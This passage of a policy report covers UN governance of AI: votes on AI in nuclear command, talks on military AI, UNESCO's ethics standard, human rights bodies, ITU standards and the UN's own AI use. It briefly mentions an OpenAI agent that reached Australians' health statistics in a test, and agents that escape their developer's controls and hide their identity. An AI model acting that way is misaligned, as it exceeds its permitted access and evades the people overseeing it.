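Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, voted against the resolution. Britain, France and the United States had jointly committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Opposing the resolution therefore doesn't mean wanting a machine to decide on nuclear war. The resolution's scope may explain part of the opposition. It covers command, control and communications, which include the sensors, data links and software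 that feed information to leaders, and a state might want AI there while leaving the launch decision to a person. Nuclear powers also dislike telling outsiders how these systems work, and nobody could verify compliance without that information.

The vote weakens the argument that repeated resolutions will create binding custom. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that a long series of General Assembly resolutions condemning the use of nuclear weapons fell short of proving a legal ban, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. Fifty-three states, including most of those with nuclear weapons, voted against the resolution on AI in nuclear command or abstained. A narrower statement on the decision to use nuclear weapons would have a better chance, because several nuclear powers have already accepted the principle.

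### Three days in Geneva

The talks the Assembly had ordered took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first UN gathering of their kind on military AI. The United States did not attend, so no American official was there to explain or defend Maven, one of the systems under discussion. American forces had used Maven to help identify targets in Iran during air strikes between February and April.

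Many participants argued that such systems speed up fighting and leave people less time to judge what the software recommends. A commander who must approve a target in seconds may still be formally "in control." This phrase, which diplomats often repeat, is therefore too weak, and a rule that requires only a human signature would achieve little. Governments would have to agree on how much time and information the person needs, which varies greatly between shooting down a missile and bombing a building.

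Participants considered a legally binding ban on AI in targeting, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill, but did not agree on any of them. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, although most participants thought further talks would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states use the following months to work out what the Assembly could do next. The UN's disarmament office was to summarise the talks for the Assembly's autumn session.

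Information exchanges are probably the most realistic of the three choices. Armies could describe how they test targeting software and train its users without revealing the software itself. But the exchanges would be much less useful without the United States, Russia and Israel, which all voted against the Geneva talks.

Negotiations on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject, show how far the wider talks have to go. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Delegates from more than 120 states met in Geneva on 16 November 2026, when Guterres urged them to move towards a binding agreement, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). About 100 countries tried to start negotiating one but failed. In the General Assembly, 163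 states supported a resolution on these weapons, apparently in this autumn's votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

With that much support, the Assembly could vote to set up separate treaty negotiations, and no single government could stop them. It did this for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states adopted in 2017. By October 2025, 74 states had joined it, but none had nuclear weapons.

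## UNESCO's ethics standard and the human rights bodies

UNESCO's member states adopted the first worldwide standard on AI in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Governments have had five years to act on it, longer than on any of the General Assembly's AI resolutions. The standard is therefore a good test of whether UN norms change what states and companies do. The UN's human rights bodies took up AI slightly earlier, and they can rely on treaties that already bind most governments.

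### What governments accepted in 2021

Governments apply UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures they choose. No court can enforce it, and UNESCO can't penalise a government that ignores it. According to a UNESCO brochure, all 193 states that then belonged to UNESCO adopted it by acclamation. The UN also has 193 members, but the two memberships differed slightly. The United States had left UNESCO in 2018, and UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that it joined the negotiations only as an observer.

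The Recommendation begins with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies. Ten principles follow:

- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness
- sustainability
- privacy
- human oversight
- transparency, including the ability to explain a system's decisions
- responsibility
- public awareness
- governance that adapts and involves many groups.

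The rest is mostly advice to governments in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy, and health.

Some of the advice is specific. Users should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, and to ask for a person. Governments should not give AI systems legal personality, so that a person or organisation always remains responsible. Developers from countries with ethical standards should follow them when exporting AI to countries without them. States should also help to develop international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", an idea similar to the common baselines that Guterres requested in November 2026. Governments accepted this idea five years ago but still haven't agreed on the levels.

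The Recommendation is weakest on frontier AI. Its principle on safety and security is only two sentences long, and in the second, governments expected safe AI to come from privacy-protecting access to good data. They were thinking mainly of software that makes decisions about people, such as a program that ranks job applicants, not of agents that break out of a developer's test environment.

### Social scoring and mass surveillance

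The Recommendation's firmest limit is that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring usually means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them better or worse in unrelated parts of life. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reports that Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the text, said such technologies are invasive and infringe human rights, but did not name any country.

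This sentence is weaker than the ban the newspaper called it, because its verb is "should" and governments left both terms undefined. A state that films every street and identifies every face can therefore say that it is fighting crime.

China was among the states that adopted the Recommendation, as Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2022) noted. Nine months after the adoption, the UN's human rights office published an assessment of the Xinjiang region that described severe restrictions on Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, including large-scale surveillance. Most of the evidence predated the Recommendation, so the assessment does not prove that China broke its word. But China rejected the assessment, and there is little sign that its police treat the Recommendation as a limit on surveillance.

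Part of the sentence is now law in the European Union, whose AI Act prohibits social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The European Commission proposed both prohibitions in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members voted, so the EU can't have taken them from the finished Recommendation.

### One country's readiness assessment

UNESCO's main tool for putting the Recommendation into practice is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire about whether a country has the laws, skills and infrastructure to use AI ethically. UNESCO launched it in Prague in December 2022. The questions cover five areas: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* divides each group of questions into indicators, some statistical and some descriptive.

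Chile was one of the first countries to complete the process. UNESCO worked with the government and a consultancy, Foresight, for about a year. They found very fast internet, but high-speed fixed networks had reached only 10 per cent in rural areas by 2022, compared with 70 per cent in urban ones. Public spending on research was low, at 0.34 per cent of GDP in 2020, and AI talent was more than twice as concentrated among men as among women. UNESCO (2025) also found that ministries didn't coordinate clearly on data, which made it hard for them to share information quickly and securely.

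More than 300 experts, campaigners and members of the public then gave their views. UNESCO recommended stronger laws on data protection and cybersecurity, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. It also suggested that municipalities write their own AI strategies and that the government retrain workers whose jobs AI might affect.

Aisén Etcheverry, then the science minister, said the government had used the results in an update of the national AI policy, according to UNESCO. Her government also proposed a law that would sort AI systems into four risk levels, with ethical principles in line with the Recommendation. Chile's Chamber of Deputies passed the bill on 13 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Draft law on AI regulation*.

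After Chile elected a new government, the science ministry was preparing in September 2026 to replace the bill's preventive, European-inspired model with a more flexible one, according to *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026). In November the bill was still moving through the Senate, where its supporters wanted rules proportionate to each technology's actual effects (CNN Chile, *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*, 2026). Chile has also passed a stronger data protection law, as UNESCO recommended, but in October a Senate committee backed a proposal to delay it by a year, to December 2027, to give companies and public bodies more time to prepare (Senado de Chile, *Protección de datos personales*, 2026).

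The assessment changed a policy and contributed to a bill, but Chile still has no general AI law. CADE's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* reports that the drafters drew on the OECD's recommendations as well as UNESCO's. The bill's risk levels resemble those in the EU's AI law. UNESCO's principles are general enough that the new government can drop the risk levels and still claim to follow the principles.

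### Results in other countries

In November 2025 UNESCO said that over 70 countries were carrying out its AI readiness assessment, but it did not say that all of them had finished. India published its report at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 (CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*).

The programme depends on a few donors. According to UNESCO's 2025 account, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private American organisation, supported assessments in 15 countries and Japan supported them in 24. The European Commission is paying for work in 18. Together, the three donors cover at most 57 countries, since some may be counted twice.

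Many of the findings concern basic needs. In Kenya, 44 per cent of people in towns but only 17 per cent of people in rural areas had internet access. In South Africa, 15 per cent of people had basic computer skills, compared with a global average of about 44 per cent. In Senegal, farming tools trained only on data from French-speaking cities worked badly in the countryside. These findings can help a minister decide where to spend money, but they don't show whether the police use AI lawfully.

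Several governments have used their assessments, or international standards more broadly, to write AI strategies. Laos's technology minister called his country's assessment a "strategic compass" for its national AI strategy, according to AI Spectrum India's *Lao PDR sets course for national AI strategy*. *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) notes that the country had no finished AI strategy and that responsibility was fragmented. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay wrote in September that Costa Rica based its strategy on international frameworks instead of inventing a framework.

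This influence is real, but it is mostly on plans. It is also hard to know what these governments would have done otherwise, because a country that invites UNESCO to assess it probably wanted an AI strategy already. The assessment seems most useful to governments that want to act but lack the staff to work out how. A government that wants to score or spy on its citizens can decline to take part, or take part and ignore the findings it dislikes.

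### Checking a single system

UNESCO's other tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, examines one AI system instead of a whole country. A ministry that wants software to flag suspicious welfare claims, for example, would follow roughly these steps under the Recommendation:

1. Officials decide whether AI suits the task at all, and rule it out if it would violate human rights.
2. They predict who could be harmed, paying particular attention to vulnerable people, and plan how to prevent it.
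3. They involve the public and specialists from several fields, and have outsiders review the work.
4. The developer tests the system before release, in real conditions if necessary.
5. Officials publish the assessment "where appropriate" and keep monitoring the system once it is in use.

These steps would catch many bad purchases if officials followed them honestly. The main weakness is that the ministry assesses its own project and can decide that publication isn't appropriate. The European Commission's project is testing the tool alongside the readiness assessments, so it is too early to tell how often officials will change or abandon a system because of what they find.

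The tool fits frontier AI less well. A welfare ministry knows what its software is for and whom it will affect. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list everyone who will use it or every task they will give it, so the second step is much harder.

### Do governments report back?

UNESCO can put little pressure on governments beyond public embarrassment, so it matters whether they report on what they have done. When UNESCO announced the Recommendation, Audrey Azoulay, then its director-general, said the organisation would ask states to report regularly on their progress.

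UNESCO has published results from country reports on its open science recommendation, which its members adopted at the same 2021 conference as the AI recommendation. By June 2025, 77 countries, or about 40 per cent of UNESCO's members, had sent reports, according to UNESCO's *A step towards global open science monitoring* (2025). No comparable results for the AI recommendation appear to be public.

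Even a complete set of reports would have limited value, because each government would be assessing itself. A state that denies conducting mass surveillance will not report any. Outside groups could use the reports to catch contradictions, but they would have to do their own investigations.

### The American withdrawal

The United States will leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026. When the State Department announced the decision in July 2025, it said the country would remain a full member until that date (Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025)), but the Congressional Research Service already counts it as a non-member. The department complained of UNESCO's "outsized focus" on the UN's development goals, which it called a "globalist, ideological agenda", according to South Asian Herald's *United States to withdraw from UNESCO by end of 2026*.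 It also objected to the admission of Palestine. This will be the third American departure, about three years after the country last rejoined (Africanews' *US leaves UNESCO again* (2025)).

The US withdrawal removes about 8 per cent of UNESCO's budget and the American vote on any revision of the Recommendation. UNESCO will also lose its standing to ask Washington for a progress report. Axios noted that experts expect China to gain influence in the UN system as a result. If UNESCO's members ever update the Recommendation to cover frontier AI, they will do so with China but without the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

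But this will have almost no practical effect on American companies. The United States never voted for the Recommendation, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no legal duty to follow it. The readiness assessments are also unlikely to lose funding, since the US government isn't among the donors UNESCO named in 2025.

### What the human rights bodies can do

UNESCO's Recommendation is based on human rights treaties that are much older than AI. Separate UN bodies monitor those treaties and human rights generally.

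| Body | Who is in it | What it can do about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council | 47 states that the General Assembly elects | Pass resolutions, order reports and appoint investigators |
| High Commissioner for Human Rights | A UN official with a staff | Investigate, advise and criticise in public |
| Treaty bodies | Committees of independent experts, one for each main treaty | Interpret the treaty, question governments and, if a state agrees, hear complaints from individuals |
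| Special rapporteurs | Unpaid experts whom the Council appoints | Write to governments, visit if invited, and advise courts |
| Universal Periodic Review | All UN members, taking turns | Recommend changes to one another every four or five years |

The Human Rights Council addressed AI in a 2019 resolution on privacy, which asked the High Commissioner for a report. Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, published it in September 2021. She called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until adequate safeguards exist, and for a ban on any that cannot comply with human rights law. She also wanted governments to stop using live facial recognition in public places until they could show that it was accurate, did not discriminate and respected privacy.

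No worldwide moratorium followed. Some companies had already stopped selling facial recognition to the police for other reasons. Amazon suspended police use of its software in June 2020, more than a year before Bachelet's report, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Public anger and worried customers seem to have moved Amazon faster than the UN could have.

The treaty bodies have explained how existing treaties apply to new software. In 2020 the committee on racial discrimination advised states to check that police algorithms do not single out ethnic groups, and in 2021 the committee on children's rights issued similar guidance on digital technology. Judges give weight to such guidance. But individuals can complain to a committee only if their government has accepted its complaints procedure, and the United States and China, the two countries with the most frontier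 developers, have not accepted any of these procedures.

The Human Rights Council's periodic reviews cover every country in principle. Governments can use them to ask one another about police cameras or welfare software, and the state under review chooses which recommendations to accept. The United States did not attend its scheduled review in November 2025, and the Council has no way to compel it to attend.

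### A Dutch algorithm in court

A Dutch welfare case shows how existing law can stop a harmful system. From 2014, Dutch law allowed authorities to combine up to 17 kinds of government data, including work, tax, housing and debt records, in a system called SyRI. The software flagged people who seemed more likely to commit benefit or tax fraud, and officials could then investigate them. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods.

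A group of Dutch civil rights organisations and two writers sued the state, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. In September 2019 Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief supporting them. He argued that the system treated whole poor neighbourhoods as suspect.

On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government had refused to disclose how the model worked, so neither the judges nor the people it flagged could check it for bias. The judges could not establish whether the software learned from data, as many AI systems do, or only applied fixed rules. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

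Alston helped, but it was the Dutch court that had the power to set the law aside. The Dutch constitution requires judges to do so when a national law conflicts with a binding treaty provision, and the government obeyed the ruling. The victory was incomplete, because in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed another law, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by critics, on sharing data between authorities.

### Whether existing law is enough

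Many human rights lawyers argue that governments don't need new treaties to deal with AI, because existing ones already protect privacy, equality and fair trials, whatever technology a state uses. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on these rights, doesn't mention facial recognition or telephones, but courts have had no trouble applying privacy law to wiretaps. Relying on existing treaties also has a big practical advantage over everything negotiators have tried since 2024, because most governments have already ratified these treaties and nobody has to wait for consensus.

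UN human rights bodies cannot compel anyone to comply. They depend on national courts and willing governments, and many countries have neither. Even a binding judgment may go unenforced. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated a protester's rights by using facial recognition to find him on the Moscow metro. By then Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights and passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments.

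Politics can also stop UN bodies from even discussing a case. In October 2022 the Human Rights Council rejected a proposal to debate the Xinjiang assessment, with 17 members in favour, 19 against and 11 abstaining. China has no veto in the Council, but it had enough support there to block the debate.

Human rights treaties bind states, which leaves companies as a further gap. The UN tried to fill it with the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should look for and prevent harm their business might cause, and victims should have a remedy. The principles are voluntary, but they have led to some binding law. In 2017, for example, France required its largest companies to plan for and prevent serious human rights abuses in their operations and supply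 chains.

UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 2,972 companies and found that they were adopting AI faster than they were developing rules for it or disclosing what they did, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. The study can't show whether these companies would have done even less to govern AI without UN principles.

Existing law is even harder to apply to frontier AI. When an OpenAI agent reached Australians' health statistics, no state had decided to spy on anyone. Australia has to protect privacy on its own territory but couldn't supervise the test. The United States could have supervised it, but has long maintained that its duties under the Covenant stop at its borders. The UN's Human Rights Committee has said since 2018 that states must guard against foreseeable threats from private companies, so a lawyer could plausibly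 argue that a government which knowingly lets a company run a dangerous system is failing to protect the right to life. But courts usually act after somebody has been harmed, so a government that wants dangerous models tested before release would still need to pass a law requiring it.

Existing law is most useful when a government uses AI on its own people and independent judges can stop it. The law offers much less protection against a foreign developer's mistake.

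### The dispute over rights language

Governments disagree about how prominent human rights should be in UN texts on AI. Ayalew and colleagues, writing in EJIL: Talk!, conclude from the July 2026 statements in Geneva that countries are divided over the need for a rights-based approach. Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China were among those that left out human rights, and the Group of 77's statement also omitted the words "dignity" and "freedom".

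Japan's record suggests that the division is less deep than it appears from the statements. Japan is paying for readiness assessments in 24 countries to help apply a standard whose first value is human rights, so it is unlikely to have left the phrase out because it objects to it.

Some governments have reason to avoid the phrase, because critics could quote it when the police buy new cameras. Others worry that rich countries will make sharing technology conditional on human rights. The Recommendation partly addresses that worry. Its preamble cites the UN's 1986 declaration on the right to development, and its principle of fairness gives the most technologically advanced countries a "responsibility of solidarity" to share AI's benefits with the least advanced.

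Negotiators looking for rights language for the "common understandings" of 2027 could start with UNESCO's ethics standard. The developing countries in UNESCO accepted its wording in 2021, and so did China, Japan and Türkiye. The United States did not, and it would probably object to the passage on sharing AI's benefits at least as strongly as to the one on surveillance.

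## Technical standards, the other agencies and the UN's own use of AI

Companies follow some UN texts although no law requires them to. The ITU began in 1865 as an agreement on sending telegrams across borders, and its engineering standards now help phones, networks and video formats from different makers work together. Its members include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. Supporters hope the ITU can set standards for AI as it did for telephones, and act faster than the General Assembly.

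### How the ITU makes a standard

Work on an ITU standard starts with a "question", such as how to measure the quality of speech on a network, and several members must promise to help answer it. Experts from companies and governments then write a draft. ITU's *Standards development* calls the process "contribution-driven", so the members who can spare engineers to write proposals have the most influence.

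Once the experts think a draft is mature, the ITU posts it online for four weeks. If nobody asks for more than small corrections, it becomes a standard. If somebody does, the experts revise it and post it for three more weeks, or take it to their next meeting. According to the ITU's *Standards approval*, companies and governments have equal opportunities in this process, which takes two months on average. In the early 1990s, approval and publication took about four years.

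Two months is much less time than governments needed to agree on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but it doesn't include drafting, which can take far longer. Standards with regulatory implications also have to go through a slower procedure. A pass mark for a frontier model's safety test would probably have such implications, so the ITU's speed would help least with the most important rules.

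The ITU says companies generally comply with its voluntary standards because the standards guarantee that networks can connect. A manufacturer won't sell many phones if they can't call other phones. Companies don't have the same incentive to follow safety standards, because a chatbot works just as well if its developer never tested whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

Developers need some other reason to follow a safety standard, such as demand from customers. Anthropic and Microsoft have obtained certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations manage AI, and these certificates reassure business customers. Two bodies outside the UN, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish the standard. A certificate covers a company's procedures and doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

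### The ITU's work on AI

The ITU has more than 470 AI standards and related publications, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), though this total includes unfinished ones. Many are about using AI to run networks or compress images. One new standard sets out how to assess the environmental impact of AI systems.

Some of the newer work is more relevant to frontier risk. One study group is writing standards on security threats to AI agents and on how agents prove their identity. In July 2026 the ITU announced a focus group on agents, which will look for ways to keep them accountable throughout their use, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Focus groups do preparatory work for standards but can't issue them. A reliable identity system could help a government find out quickly whose agent had entered its database.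 It would be less useful for keeping the agent out, because an agent that has escaped its developer's controls may not identify itself honestly.

The ITU is also working on benchmarks, the common tests used to compare models. Tanner and colleagues report that a Chinese research academy used the ITU's July summit to launch an initiative for pooling evaluation tools and benchmarks worldwide. Common tests would make governments less dependent on those that companies design for their own models. But neither American nor Chinese officials are likely to trust a test that they think the other country controls.

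The ITU, ISO and IEC coordinate some of their work and share a database of more than 800 AI standards and technical publications, including some from the engineers' association IEEE. The database is a partial version of the standards exchange that the Advisory Body proposed. Developers can use it to find relevant standards, but must still decide what to do when two of them differ.

In December 2025, about 270 people from 49 countries attended the three bodies' AI standards summit in Seoul. In a joint statement, the bodies promised to "deepen the understanding" of how standards affect human rights and to involve more people in writing standards. The statement, as given in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), contains no deadlines and lists no standards that the bodies would change.

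### Company heads and Chinese cameras

The ITU's best-known AI activity is the AI for Good summit, which it has held since 2017. More than 12,000 people from 177 countries came to Geneva for the summit and a related UN forum in July 2026. The programme included a start-up contest, a robotics challenge for young people and a film festival. The summit is more like a trade fair than a negotiation, and is probably more useful to a health official looking for software than to a regulator.

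Critics worry that the ITU is too careful not to offend the companies it invites. Abeba Birhane, a researcher who served on the Advisory Body, gave a keynote at the 2025 summit. She said the organisers pressed her shortly before her talk to remove a slide about Meta's use of pirated data, along with references to Palestine and Israel.

The AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU launched in July 2026, gives companies a more permanent place. Its chairs are President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission to expand access* (2026) lists 44 founding members, 27 of them from companies and investment firms. Only eight represent national governments, and neither the United States nor China is among them. No member comes from a trade union or human rights group.

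The commission can't approve standards, but its members include people who know frontier AI well, such as Jack Clark of Anthropic, so it will mainly influence what governments and UN agencies pay attention to. ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* lists the concentration of computing power and data among its subjects. The heads of Amazon and Nvidia, which benefit from this concentration, will therefore help decide how the commission describes it. In *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), Axios doubted that the group would reach concrete goals and thought it might do best at bringing AI to the 2.2 billion people who lack internet access. That seems right, since the telecoms companies on the commission would gain customers.

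An older dispute concerns standards proposed by Chinese companies. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) said the proposals would have let different companies' surveillance equipment work together, and linked them to China's repression of Uyghurs. South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* noted that developing countries more often adopt ITU standards as policy. The proposals could therefore have had effects far from China.

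UKTIN's *ITU International Telecommunication Union*, a British guide for the telecoms industry, says that technical merit matters much more than any country's position in highly technical work. This is a fair defence of standards for optical cables but a weaker one for facial recognition, because a standard that lets every camera in a city share its data can be excellent engineering and also make it easier to follow a dissident.

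Western companies are partly responsible for China's influence at the ITU. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* reported that European and North American companies participate heavily in other standards bodies, including IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force. If they send their best engineers to those bodies instead, Chinese engineers will write more of the ITU's drafts. ZTE's chief executive now also sits on the AI for Good commission.

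### What governments decided in Doha

The ITU's member governments meet every four years to set its programme. In November 2026, 179 of them met for three weeks in Doha, and 158 signed the results, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reports that the governments agreed the ITU should promote secure AI that works across different systems, support international AI standards and help developing countries build skills.

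These priorities are close to the ITU's previous mandate. In *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, governments told the ITU to work on AI "related to telecommunications", for example to make networks more efficient. Standards for agents that communicate over a network fit that description well, but it would be harder to justify a test of what information a chatbot can provide about pathogens.

The United States had wanted to narrow the mandate. Anthony Rutkowski, who opposed the proposal, wrote in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* that it would have barred the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation or ethics. It would also have replaced "artificial intelligence" in the resolution with "super intelligence", a term that does not fit software that predicts the quality of a phone call. The United States and Canada had helped propose the original resolution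 in 2022. African, Arab and European countries, Australia, and China jointly with India and Vietnam suggested more modest changes.

The ITU lets only authorised users read the conference's Final Acts, so outsiders can't yet check how much of the American proposal the conference adopted. The priorities the ITU has announced still refer to AI and AI standards, which suggests that the proposal failed at least in part. But they do not mention ethics or regulation.

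Money may limit the ITU's AI work as much as its mandate does. Its staff had asked for more funding to sustain and expand this work. According to the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), the EU wanted no increase at Doha in the unit that the ITU uses to calculate members' dues, even to cover inflation. It also wanted the ITU to stay within its mandate and avoid duplicating other bodies. If governments hold down their dues while AI for Good keeps growing, the ITU will depend more on companies.

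### What the other agencies have produced

The World Health Organization (WHO) has probably had the clearest effect on how people use AI. In March 2021 it recommended software as an alternative to human readers of chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening of people aged 15 or over. Many poor countries have few radiologists. Health ministries had a specific decision to make and trusted the WHO's judgement, and the Global Fund, a large international donor, has since helped to pay for such software.

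The WHO's general guidance on AI has been harder to turn into action. In 2021 it published six ethical principles for AI in health, and in 2024 it added more than 40 recommendations on models that can handle text, images and other kinds of data. One was that governments should require independent audits, after release, of any such model used on a large scale. That is more demanding than anything in the General Assembly's resolutions, but few governments have required these audits.

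The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated in 2025 that one in four workers worldwide has a job with some exposure to generative AI, and that 3.3 per cent of jobs are in the most exposed group. Women are about twice as likely as men to hold those jobs, largely because so many do clerical work. Exposure means that AI could do some of a job's tasks, not that the worker will lose the job. The researchers scored tasks partly by surveying 1,640 workers in Poland, so the estimates are less certain for countries such as Malawi or Bolivia. The World Bank and the ILO applied an earlier version of the exposure index to Latin America.

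UNICEF's guidance on AI and children set out nine requirements in 2021, including privacy, safety and explanations a child can understand. Scotland adopted the guidance in its AI strategy that year. In January 2026 UNICEF, the ITU, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child and more than 60 partners issued a joint statement on children's rights and AI. Such broad support makes the statement a good starting point for the child safety pledge Guterres has proposed.

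The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) counted about 54,000 generative AI inventions with patent filings from 2014 to 2023. More than 38,000 came from China, six times as many as from the United States, though patent counts don't measure the quality of the inventions. WIPO also builds AI, including translation software that other UN organisations use.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) surveyed people in 21 countries for its 2025 report on human development. About half thought that AI could automate their jobs, but six in ten expected it to create opportunities for them. The survey helps to explain why many governments at the UN are more eager to gain access to AI than to restrain it.

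UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reported in 2025 that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40 per cent of the world's corporate spending on research and development. Its staff support the UN commission that set up the working group on data governance, which gives UNCTAD direct access to governments.

In 2024 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published draft guidelines for governments writing a strategy on military AI. Defence ministries can use them without waiting for agreement in the General Assembly. That year UNIDIR also started a series of expert discussions on AI and security with Microsoft, so the question of company influence applies to UNIDIR as well as the ITU.

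### Sixty bodies and one working group

The UN system's directory of its own AI projects grew from 406 entries in 2024 to 729 in 2025. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, but it also shows how many agencies now want a role in AI. In 2025 the ITU alone found that it had more than 100 AI activities and reviewed which to expand, keep or end.

The Inter-Agency Working Group on AI is meant to coordinate this work. It brings together more than 60 UN bodies and is co-chaired by the ITU and UNESCO. The group produced the UN's ethical principles for its own use of AI and a paper on AI governance, and it helps maintain a public, searchable version of the directory. It also relayed agencies' views on the Global Dialogue.

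Some agencies cooperate well. The WHO, the ITU and WIPO run a joint initiative on AI for health, in which the WHO covers medical evidence, the ITU technical standards and WIPO patents. Other agencies duplicate each other's work. UNESCO, the ITU and UNDP each have their own method for assessing whether a country is ready for AI. The methods differ somewhat in focus, with UNESCO's more about ethics and the ITU's more about infrastructure and technical use, but a small ministry may have to collect much of the same information several times.

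The working group can point out this duplication but can't stop it. The agencies are independent and often compete for the same donors, so giving up a readiness assessment can mean giving up the grant that pays for it. The Assembly has now assigned the group to map the UN's training and other capacity-building on AI. With that map, donors could fund one joint assessment per country, which would probably reduce duplication more than another request to coordinate.

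### The UN's own rules for AI

In September 2022, the heads of the UN's organisations endorsed ten principles for how those organisations use AI. The principles draw on the UNESCO Recommendation and resemble what the UN asks of governments. Under them, an AI system should have a defined purpose and be no more intrusive than necessary. People should know when it influences a decision about them, and a human should always oversee it. Organisations must not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. They should also carry out impact assessments and audits, and protect whistle-blowers.

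Later policies have added detail. In 2024 the committee that coordinates management across the UN system produced a framework that each organisation can adapt into its own AI policy. The World Food Programme has an AI strategy for 2025 to 2027, and the ITU has guidelines for staff who use generative AI. The ITU has also reviewed the AI tools its staff use, with the stated purpose of "strengthen[ing] operational effectiveness". That is a reasonable aim, but the review was not the kind of audit the principles call for.

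One of the UN's better uses of AI is an ITU map for disaster warnings. It shows where people live outside mobile coverage and so wouldn't receive an alert about a flood or storm. The map covers 33 countries, and the ITU has been training regulators in Somalia and Madagascar to use it. Its purpose is clear, and the software estimates where networks reach but isn't used to decide what any individual gets. Errors could still do harm if officials wrongly believed that a village had coverage.

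The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, has a much more contested record in Bangladesh. From 2018 it and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered hundreds of thousands of Rohingya refugees, using software that recognises people by their fingerprints and irises. The EU's AI law now treats identifying people in asylum cases as a high-risk use of AI. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had given Myanmar, whose army the refugees had fled, data on at least 830,000 Rohingya so that Myanmar could check who might return. All but one of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said that UNHCR staff had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. The group also found that UNHCR had not carried out the full data impact assessment its own policy required.

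UNHCR disputed this account. It said its staff had asked refugees for permission to share their data and had explained that they would receive aid even if they refused. Twenty-four interviews can't establish what staff told hundreds of thousands of people. But consent means little if refugees think their food depends on it, and UNHCR could have foreseen that risk. UNHCR already had a written policy on data protection, so the case shows that such a policy was not enough. The registration began four years before the UN adopted its AI principles, so it isn't evidence that UNHCR ignored them.

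In 2025 a research centre at the UN University created two AI avatars, one of them a fictional refugee from Sudan called Amina, whom people could question online. Participants in a workshop objected that real refugees can speak for themselves. A researcher involved described the project as an experiment and not a proposed solution. The project probably harmed nobody, but it was hard to reconcile with the UN's existing principles that AI should be used only where necessary and that the people it affects should take part in designing it.

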